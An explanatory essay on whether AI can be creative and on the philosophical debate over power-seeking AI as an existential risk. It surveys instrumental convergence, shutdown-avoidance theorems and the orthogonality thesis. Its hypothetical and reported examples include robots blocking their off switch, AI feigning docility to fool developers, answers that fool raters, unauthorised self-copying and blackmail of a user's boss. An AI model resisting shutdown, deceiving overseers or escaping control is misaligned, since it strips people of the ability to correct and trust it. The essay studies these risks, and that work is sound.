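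A model that fails to predict what people will do may still have good ideas, since it might have found something everyone else missed. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review 192 proposals and papers without knowing their source. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI's proposals scored 50 for chance of success and the human papers scored 71. The proposals that resembled no human paper scored even lower, at 47. But the human papers had an advantage, because researchers tend to publish the ideas that worked. None of the six models was among the most capable of 2026, and proposals from one of them scored higher than the human papers on soundness and contribution.

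The results are very different when an AI system can easily test its ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train small language models out of ten faults, including deception and flattery. They also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 82 per cent of the gap to a perfect score in one run, while six researchers' methods closed 20 per cent on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

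Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. But an employer who wants a solution has no reason to make the contest even. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. An AI system needs to be good at judging ideas before testing them when each test takes a person 100 hours, but not when each test takes half an hour. We can't tell from these studies whether feelings would improve its judgement, or whether more practice at predicting results would be enough.

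### Who chose the problem?

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that AI can produce something original, because the answer to an open problem is new by definition and a computer can check it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

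It is harder to say which of Boden's three kinds of creativity the proof involved. In October, an OpenAI model had proved a weaker result called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said this earlier proof used many ideas that people had "toyed with" but never managed to put together. That sounds like combinatorial creativity. His first impression of the full proof was that it used something completely different. Nobody yet understands the full proof well enough to say whether it changed the rules of the field.

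Claude contributed much more than routine calculation. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics. One of Claude's suggestions set the length of a chain of technical steps in the argument, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

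The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof, but it has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, because it wrote the rules before anyone expected AI to do this kind of work. Its president still called the announcement historic. The institute can question who deserves the credit without doubting that the theorem is true, just as philosophers can admire a picture and deny that its maker was creative.

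The motive behind the proof was human. After graduating from Harvard in 2014, Alpöge told CNN Türk that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Bernhard Riemann had posed the problem more than 150 years earlier, and people also posed the hundreds of other long-standing problems that AI has helped to solve since September 2026. Claude may not have wanted to settle the question before Alpöge asked it to help, and it evidently didn't need to. Mathematicians probably spend far more time trying to answer questions than choosing them, so a machine that never picks its own problems could still take over much of their work.

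## Why would an AI without feelings or ambition endanger human survival?

Marvin Minsky imagined a machine tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) retells the story, in which the machine might rationally turn the planet, and everyone on it, into computers to work on the problem. The story is a good introduction to the standard argument that AI could wipe us out, because the machine destroys people to get more computers for finding a proof, without hating them or wanting to rule them.

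### The argument, premise by premise

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version of the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call it the Problem of Power-Seeking. In simplified form, it has four premises:

1. People build a highly capable AI agent.
2. The agent's final goal differs from what people want.
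3. Staying in operation, gaining resources and avoiding interference help with almost any goal, so the agent pursues them.
4. This brings the agent into conflict with people, and the agent wins.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes the kind of agent the first premise requires. It must have *advanced capability*, meaning it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. It must do *agentic planning*, meaning it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans that serve its objectives. It must also have *strategic awareness*, meaning its model represents fairly accurately what it could gain from having power over people. A chess engine plans ahead well but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the chessboard.

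Agentic planning requires goals in the weak sense, but none of Carlsmith's conditions requires feelings. Bales and colleagues state that the argument does not assume AI will be conscious or have "humanlike beliefs and desires". Bostrom left open whether a *superintelligence*, an intellect that greatly exceeds ours in virtually every domain, would experience anything. The argument does assume that AI will have goals, which is a stronger assumption. Carlsmith argues that developers will want goal-directed systems because they are good at complex tasks, while the researcher Eric Drexler argues that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of this kind. Drexler may be right that this is possible, but companies already sell AI agents.

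The second premise relies on Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, making a system more intelligent does not by itself give it better goals.

Bales and colleagues describe two ways training could produce a goal nobody intended. In *reward misspecification*, developers reward the wrong thing. For example, a system rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect points instead of winning the race. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns a goal that leads to good behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Another system learned to collect apples and avoid monsters, picking up shields to protect itself, and it kept collecting shields where there were no monsters. Neither system needed feelings to go wrong, and neither had a goal hostile to people.

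The third premise is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that many different final goals favour the same means. Stuart Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. A sufficiently capable robot would realise that "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", a line quoted in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021). If coffee is its only goal and somebody reaches for the off switch before it has delivered the cup, a plan that includes blocking the switch is better than one that lets the robot be switched off. After the delivery, it has no reason to resist. The robot doesn't fear being switched off, and fear would add nothing to the calculation, so defenders of the argument aren't persuaded by the reply that AI has no biological drive to survive.

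However, a machine may have difficulty being sure that it has finished. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, recount a thought experiment by Bostrom in which people tell a very powerful AI to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI makes them but can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps checking and eventually converts the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips.

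Other means are useful for similar reasons. A system that proves theorems could use money to hire research assistants or rent computers. But a system whose goal is to do nothing has no use for money, and one means can be useful to an AI when another isn't. Most lists of these means include self-improvement, yet Salib has argued that a rational AI might avoid it. An AI that builds a more capable successor can't be sure the successor will share its goals, the same problem we face with AI.

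The fourth premise requires only that AI and people compete for the same things. AI need not dislike people, just as a company that drains a marsh need not dislike the frogs living there. Bales and colleagues give several reasons why AI might win such a competition. It might be far better than people at making money or developing weapons. Software is easy to copy, so many capable systems could work together. People might also hand power over to AI, for example by letting it control military drones. Developers might release a dangerous system because they are racing their competitors, or because it behaved well until its release.

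The argument therefore assumes that the AI has goals, but not that it has feelings. It involves ambition only in the sense that the AI would seek power as a means to something else.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Turner and colleagues tried to state the third premise mathematically. They used a standard model from reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of situations and the actions that lead from one to another. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. The researchers asked what optimal policies for different reward functions have in common in the same environment.

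As a simple example, an agent must choose between shutting down and staying on. Shutting down leads to one permanent outcome. If the agent stays on, it can settle permanently into any one of three outcomes: making coffee, cleaning windows or sorting post. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw a reward for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution.

The agent will stay on unless shutdown has the highest reward of the four. Since we drew all the rewards in the same way, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest one:

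P(staying on is best) = 3/4

If staying on gives an agent *n* possible outcomes, the probability that it prefers to stay on is n/(n + 1), or 99 per cent when *n* is 99. The agent has no special attachment to existence, and when *n* is 3 it prefers to shut down a quarter of the time. It usually stays on because there are more ways for that choice to turn out best.

The theorems also hold without random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 10 in only six. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the example of the video game Pac-Man, with one outcome where a ghost kills the player and two where the player survives to eat a cherry or an apple. Every assignment of rewards that makes death the best outcome has two rearrangements that make survival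 best. In general, if one choice keeps open *n* times as many similar outcomes as another, at least *n* times as many rearrangements favour the first choice.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's *power* in a situation as, roughly, the reward it could get from then on by acting as well as possible, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose each outcome's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets 1/2 on average, while one that can still choose the best of three outcomes gets 3/4. Power in this sense covers much more than domination. For example, a person gains it by learning to drive.

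The three-in-four figure depends on our knowing nothing about the agent's goal. It changes a lot once we know something:

| How the four outcomes get their rewards | How often staying on is best |
|---|---|
| Independent draws from the same distribution | 75% |
| Independent draws between 0 and 1, then developers add 0.2 to shutdown | 55% |
| Independent draws between 0 and 1, then developers add 0.5 to shutdown | 27% |
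| The three outcomes after staying on always share one reward, and shutdown has its own | 50% |
| Only making coffee earns anything | 100% |
| Shutdown always earns the most | 0% |

For the second and third rows, the probability that the agent stays on is 3/4 − b + b⁴/4, where *b* is the bonus for shutting down. The same formula applies if there is no bonus but the agent receives a penalty of *b* for resisting shutdown. An agent that would stay on 75 per cent of the time without a penalty will therefore resist only 27 per cent of the time if the penalty is 0.5. Russell's robot, in the fifth row, has a known goal, so its case does not depend on counting goals.

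Trained AI systems are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli extended the results for optimal agents to any decision-making method that is *retargetable*, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game that is notoriously difficult for AI. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never left the first room whatever the reward, so its developers could not retarget it to anything outside. An algorithm that explores better can reach more rooms, and many more reward settings will make it leave the first one. Turner and Tadepalli infer that AI in 2022 was not dangerous in this way because it was not competent enough to resist its designers, so they expect the tendency to grow as AI becomes more capable.

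*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a further extension by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. During training, an agent could learn any of several goals that would all earn high rewards. Krakovna and Kramar argued formally that an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is closer to how developers make AI, but it still requires assumptions about which goals an agent could learn in training.

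### From staying on to taking over

An AI could avoid being switched off without trying to disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments show that AIs would go that far. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, an AI might find power useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. The standard argument depends on the claim that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs a correspondingly strong defence.

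Thorstad makes three objections to the theorems. The first is that a tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why we could not easily stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers other agents.

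According to Thorstad, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may favour keeping their options open, but argues that disempowering people could reduce those options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This seems a better reason to doubt extinction than to doubt disempowerment, because an AI could keep people alive, and even busy, while making sure they could not switch it off.

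Thorstad's second objection is that, if the theorems did identify a danger, it would be easy to remove. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If agents tend to go where there are more outcomes, most of them will go to Dreamland. In the small case, ten kinds of sheep-counting would reduce the chance that staying on is best from 3/4 to 3/13, or 23 per cent.

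The three-in-four figure depends partly on how we divide the world into outcomes. A defender of the theorems could reply that no intelligent agent would care which sheep it counted. But the defender would then no longer be relying on a count of outcomes, and someone could equally say that the agent does not care whether it makes coffee, cleans windows or sorts post. This objection does not apply to Russell's example, because a robot whose only goal is coffee will ignore Dreamland however many sheep there are.

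The third objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards tells us little about how the agent will behave. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Somebody with those values swapped would rob her, but that does not mean Thorstad avoided having them by luck. Each further crime he could commit adds to the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but does not make him more likely to harm her. His upbringing did not assign values to actions at random, and developers do not choose rewards at random either. Turner and colleagues anticipated this point. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but argue that it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the evidence would have to come from studying how training works, because the theorems leave training out.

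Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the argument against both critics. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and probabilities of those outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He proves that if one option lets an agent do everything another allows and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival is usually such an option, since an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing. Unlike the earlier theorems, the proof does not assume that the agent adds up rewards over time, but it does assume that the agent always chooses the option with the best average result by its own standards.

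Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and then it may be impossible to say which option gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others with a chance of 1/6. Tarsney calls an agent "easy to please" if it is happy with most outcomes. If it dislikes only one of the four, it will choose option A to rule that outcome out, since option B would leave it with a 1/6 chance. A "hard to please" agent that likes only one outcome will choose option B, which gives that outcome a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. We therefore can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

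Tarsney finds an important exception when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Taking that power would then be the better choice for almost any goal, unless the agent expected to do very well without it or to lose a great deal by trying. We can infer much less from instrumental convergence about an agent in a world like ours, where even the most powerful cannot hope for absolute power and those who pursue it run great risks. If Tarsney is right, the danger depends heavily on capability, because the same goal could be harmless in a system that would probably lose a conflict with people but dangerous in one that would probably win.

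One agent can also have more power without another having less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings simply by speaking up. Each friend has complete power over the pizza, and none has disempowered the others. Power causes conflict when the parties want different things and refuse to give way, so the fourth premise depends on the second. An AI that wanted what we want could become very powerful without harming us.

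### Would a superintelligence see that its goal was bad?

Turning the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips seems stupid, so it is natural to doubt that a superintelligence would do it. Müller and Cannon develop this doubt into an objection to the whole argument. They are willing to accept both that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. But they argue that "intelligence" means something different in each claim.

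The claim about superintelligence concerns *general intelligence*, which is like ours but greater and includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child may decide to lose so that they both enjoy the game. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental intelligence*, which is only skill at finding the means to a given goal. An argument that combines the two claims is invalid if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them.

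Müller and Cannon think that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout does not make the argument for existential risk work. In their view, a system with only instrumental intelligence will stay within its task, like existing Go programs, which play better than any human and threaten nobody. A system that can look beyond the board and consider killing its opponent should also be able to consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go. They imagine a much improved program, AlphaGo+++, and ask why it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not that killing people is bad. They conclude that no single kind of intelligence is both broad enough to make AI an existential threat and narrow enough to prevent it from questioning its goals. They accept that instrumental AI could still cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

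In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung replies that being able to question a goal differs from having a reason to change it. Dung takes the orthogonality thesis to separate intelligence from final goals, but not from moral understanding. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still care only about paperclips. It could reflect on that goal, but replacing it with a better one would probably mean fewer paperclips, so by its own standards it should keep the goal. This also answers the question about AlphaGo+++, since the thought about being turned off affects its chance of winning, while the thought that killing is bad does not.

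If Dung is right, a lack of feeling offers us no protection. A machine that felt no concern for people could understand every argument for sparing us but have no motive to act on them, unless its developers had given it a suitable goal.

But people sometimes change their final goals, so Dung has to explain why a superintelligence would not. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic biological ones, such as eating and breathing, which we don't revise. This seems weak, because people also change their religions and loyalties, which are hard to see as mere means to food and air. His better suggestion is that in reinforcement learning the reward comes from outside the system, so the process that shapes an AI's goals may be independent of its reasoning in a way that ours is not. Bales and colleagues add that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without the self-examination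 that Müller and Cannon expect from a general intelligence.

The philosopher Olle Häggström has considered another reason a superintelligence might have to be moral. Suppose that there are objective moral truths and that they can be known. A superintelligence would then know them. If *moral internalism* is also true, meaning that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right has some motivation to do it, the superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. Fewer probably hold both views, since people who believe in objective moral truths seem more likely to reject internalism.

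Dung answers that internalism is only a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitation, an internalist will conclude that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong. That conclusion may be correct, but it would not prevent the deaths.

The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning about the rest of the world may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, a superintelligence that did not respond to moral considerations would be possible, but developers might find it difficult to build one in practice. Dung's distinction between understanding and motivation weakens this argument but does not defeat it, because Railton's suggestion is about what learning tends to produce.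 Dung also leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train the full range of a superintelligence's abilities.

### Possible goals and likely goals

The weak form of the orthogonality thesis is that a highly capable AI system could have a dangerous goal, while the strong form is that it probably will unless researchers make fundamental breakthroughs. According to Salib and Goldstein, the classic arguments for the strong form depend on treating an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, relatively few of which are compatible with human survival.

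There is good evidence for the weak form. As Dung points out, developers can train a system to become excellent at earning almost any reward, including a video-game score that means nothing outside the game. A system cannot learn from rewards that it almost never receives, but the boat that circled for points shows that skill can serve a pointless goal as well as a sensible one. This refutes the claim that a clever enough AI is bound to be good, though it does not establish how probable a dangerous goal is.

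A random draw is a poor model of how AI systems get their goals. Developers' intentions, the training material and the limits of the technology make some goals much more likely than others. Salib and Goldstein observe that large language models learn by imitating human text and mostly seem to have vaguely human goals in conversation. Rejecting the random model also weakens some of the case against the classic arguments, because Gallow's negative results, as Bales and colleagues note, assume random desires too.

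Russell imagined asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it gives tumours to every living person so that it can test millions of drugs. To illustrate how language models differ from the machines in such classic arguments, Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, telling it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as it could. GPT-4o refused, saying that its goal would be to save lives without creating "unnecessary harm". This shows that a language model can interpret a dangerously worded instruction sensibly. It is weak evidence of what the model would do, however, because, as Dung describes, a system may understand morality without being motivated to act on it. Tests of how real models act are more informative.

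The way developers train AI could also make its goals less human. Salib and Goldstein point out that reasoning models first learn to imitate text, then go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. They note that AlphaZero learned board games in a very similar way, and that people found its play alien. If human-like goals come from imitation, they may become less human as reinforcement learning plays a larger part in training. Salib and Goldstein present this as a possibility, and only experiments would show how far it happens.

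Tarsney says that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. But he is not sure how much weight to give the argument overall, partly because it is unclear how hard it will be to train such tendencies out of AI.

Carlsmith divides the argument into steps, which makes it easier to see how much depends on each one. In his scenario, it becomes possible and affordable by 2070 to build powerful AI agents, and people have strong incentives to do so. Agents that share our aims are much harder to build than agents that don't but still look attractive to use. Some agents that don't share our aims seek power over people, and their power-seeking grows until humanity has lost all its power, which is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe at more than 10 per cent.

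To take invented figures, if each of Carlsmith's six steps had a 70 per cent chance, given the steps before it, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. Someone persuaded by Thorstad might accept all those figures except the one for seeking power, and reduce that to 10 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would then be about 1.7 per cent. Two people could therefore agree on five of the six steps and still reach estimates that differ sevenfold.

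Salib and Goldstein think that AI with human-like goals could be dangerous too. People rob one another and fight wars over scarce resources, and AI systems could end up in a similar competition with us, in which each side's behaviour depends on what it expects the other to do. Salib and Goldstein propose giving sufficiently capable systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring certain lawsuits, so that they have more to gain from cooperating. These rights might make conflict less likely, but an AI with harmful goals could use its property against us.

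## Does the lack of an evolved drive to survive and dominate make AI safe?

People who doubt that AI would turn against us often argue that it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. Natural selection gave animals a drive to survive, and many of them a drive to dominate their rivals, but AI has never had to compete for food or mates. In 2015 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that stories about AI taking over "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and distinguished being smart from wanting something. He found it telling that few forecasters imagined AI developing "along female lines", with great skill at solving problems and no wish to dominate anyone.

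In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador similarly argued that intelligence does not itself produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. LeCun and Zador inferred that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They still expected AI to bring new weapons and disrupt the economy, so their reassurance covers only the risk that a machine decides by itself to take over.

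The animal evidence suggests that intelligence alone doesn't create ambition, and most people who fear AI already agree. Pinker's claim that goals are separate from intelligence is very close to the orthogonality thesis, on which Bostrom based his warning. The main disagreement is about whether a machine with an ordinary goal would seek power to achieve it.

The science writer Michael Chorost goes further than Pinker and claims that an AI without feelings would be "unable to want to do anything at all". Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, quotes both writers and replies that a bulldozer with its throttle wedged open can wreck a city without feelings. Torres also borrows Häggström's example of a heat-seeking missile, which is better because the missile, unlike the bulldozer, can respond to resistance by changing course when its target swerves.

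### The argument about the coffee robot

The article by LeCun and Zador started a public argument among researchers, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell restated his coffee robot example as a mathematical model. The robot earns a reward only for delivering coffee. There is a probability *p* that a person will switch it off before it delivers, but the robot has a button that switches off the person. If a delivery is worth 1, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. It will therefore press the button however small *p* is. Russell stressed that nobody had given the robot hatred, a survival instinct or a desire for power.

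LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of its objective. Zador added that killing people is risky, because other people would retaliate. Both replies work in Russell's model. If the designers subtract a penalty *K* for harming anyone, the expected value of pressing the button falls to 1 − *K*, and the robot will leave the person alone when *K* is larger than *p*. A large enough chance that retaliation would prevent the delivery has the same effect.

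However, a penalty covers only the harms that somebody thought to include. Zador remarked that an all-powerful robot could just as well put a force field around its off switch, and Russell replied that this was one of the things he wanted to avoid. A robot penalized for hurting people but not for protecting its off switch would have a reason to choose the force field, which would kill nobody but would keep people from stopping the robot.

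The two sides also disagreed about how often competent people choose bad objectives. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved his point, since Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. The example also supports LeCun, because the company noticed the problem and changed the objective. But Facebook's software did not try to prevent the change, and Russell worries about systems that would.

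During the debate, Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, summed it up as a disagreement about whether people can solve the problem of misalignment. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell was not. If failure meant extinction, a 0.1 per cent chance of it would mean eight million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive.

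LeCun also proposed building specialised AI systems to police any that went wrong. Bengio took Russell's objection to be that the policing systems would have weapons and could be misaligned themselves. In the same discussion, LeCun said that until somebody had a visible path to autonomous systems with non-trivial intelligence, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". Companies now sell AI agents, so this is no longer a good reason to put the question off.

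### Does the malice have to be real?

In his 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, John Searle dismissed the book's central fear, that computers would set out to destroy us for reasons of their own. He thought this unrealistic "because the machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations". He accepted that only behaviour matters when a computer flies a plane or wins at chess. But he argued that a malicious superintelligence would need real malice, which a machine without consciousness can't have.

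In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), Hibbard replies that the danger of AI comes from its behaviour, regardless of what is in its mind. Searle comes close to conceding this. According to The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight. Those robots would kill people without any malice of their own.

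Searle could answer that the danger then comes from the programmer, and that a machine would never start killing by itself. But Russell's robot does start killing by itself, without malice, because a person is about to interrupt its work. Even if the robot only seems to want things, as Searle would say of both it and a chess engine, it would still press the button.

Searle's example of an artificial heart also counts against him. He pointed out that an artificial heart duplicates what a real heart does by pumping blood, which a computer model of a heart doesn't do. Likewise, an AI system that runs a power station does more than simulate an operator, because it opens and closes real valves.

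In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares avoid the problem by using "want" to describe behaviour. They say a machine wants an outcome if it reliably steers towards that outcome, whether or not it feels anything. This weak sense of desire is compatible with everything Searle says about consciousness.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that talking about AI's motives hides the difference between the goals of evolved creatures, which are lasting drives tied to a sense of self, and the "goals" of digital systems, which are narrow targets that depend on context. If nobody asks a language model anything, he writes, it will sit there until the end of time. He also quotes a reply by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that researchers at the leading companies talk about AI's motives because such talk is "useful and predictive".

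Boudry is right that the same word can cover very different things. A machine that pursues a target for one hour will not carry out a plan that takes a year. But a user can set a target that takes a year to reach, and companies have good commercial reasons to build agents that can keep working for that long. We can't tell how persistently a system pursues its targets just from the fact that it didn't evolve, so we have to look at how it behaves.

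### Breeding AI

AI may still be subject to some natural selection. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that it meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit them. AI systems differ, and companies copy the features of successful systems and abandon the rest. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, Hendrycks expects competition between companies to produce selfish AI.

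Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. People often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, which produced many gentle and obedient breeds. The outcome depends on who does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich call a population *domesticated* if humans control its reproduction, and by this standard AI is thoroughly domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild.

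Boudry and Friederich also doubt that commercial competition must make AI more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety and regulators insist on it. They admit the comparison is imperfect. An AI system has so many uses that regulators may struggle to anticipate its failures, whereas a nuclear reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways. Developers also have a poor understanding of how their systems work internally, although dog breeders bred dogs successfully for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

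Boudry and Friederich point out that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred dogs for fighting, and an army could select AI systems for killing. A clever AI might also work out what its developers were selecting for and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would already need to be selfish to do this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. But an AI with some other goal, such as making paperclips, would have the same reason to hide that goal if its developers were likely to remove it. Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave such instrumental reasons aside, so their argument doesn't answer Russell even if it succeeds.

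Training is a selection process too, but it selects among settings of a model's numbers rather than among creatures struggling to survive. Boudry, citing Eric Drexler, takes this as a reason not to expect a survival instinct. He adds that once a company has released a model, nothing about the model's future depends on whether it deceives anyone. This is a good argument against a survival instinct, but it doesn't rule out other unwanted traits. A breeder who gets rid of every dog caught stealing food will favour dogs that never steal, but also dogs that steal only when nobody is looking. Similarly, an answer that fools the rater during training earns as much reward as one that deserves it.

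*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that developers will have to judge complex AI systems mainly by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. For example, if a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, a system used a million times a day would fail about 300 times a day.

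Both sides think AI would be dangerous if it escaped human control over its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", and see a grave danger in AI systems copying themselves and competing for computing power. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) explains that such systems would be hard to get rid of because the copies that best evade our attempts to destroy them would go on to reproduce. It draws a comparison with infectious diseases, of which humans have eradicated only one, smallpox, after centuries of effort.

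They disagree about how close this is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. Müller and colleagues accept that evolution did not produce this copying, but think the copying could allow evolution to begin. Boudry replies that selfish drives would take very many generations to evolve, and that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

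### Heylighen on where values come from

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the most thorough version of the argument from biology. He starts from the fact that a living thing dies unless it keeps taking in energy and rebuilding itself. Heylighen thinks the distinction between good and bad comes from what helps or hinders this process. Evolution then gave living things internal checks that screen out harmful actions before natural selection can. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison kills it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such checks *vicarious selectors*. Humans have many of them, including pain, hunger, fear and social norms, and they often conflict.

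An AI system does not have to maintain itself. Staff keep the data centre running, and Heylighen writes that if the electricity failed, the AI would stop and do nothing to restore it. Its goals come from its users. People keep the systems they find useful, so he expects AI to be servile rather than domineering. He worries more about chatbots that encourage their users' delusions.

This describes a chatbot well, but it fits an agent less well. Suppose a company asks an agent to keep its website online, and the agent runs on the same server as the website. If that server is about to lose power, moving both to another one is part of the job. The agent would be preserving itself without any drive to do so. Russell's robot also got its goal from a user, so getting a goal from someone else doesn't guarantee that an AI will pursue it harmlessly. Heylighen accepts something like this, and imagines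 an AI that tries to save its user's job by finding incriminating evidence and blackmailing the user's boss. But he expects developers to prevent such obvious wrongs with guardrails, meaning training that teaches a model to refuse.

### The frame problem

Heylighen's most original argument is that no real intelligence could pursue a single goal in the way the paperclip story requires. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and Heylighen assumes a game of 60 turns. The number of possible sequences is:

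30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

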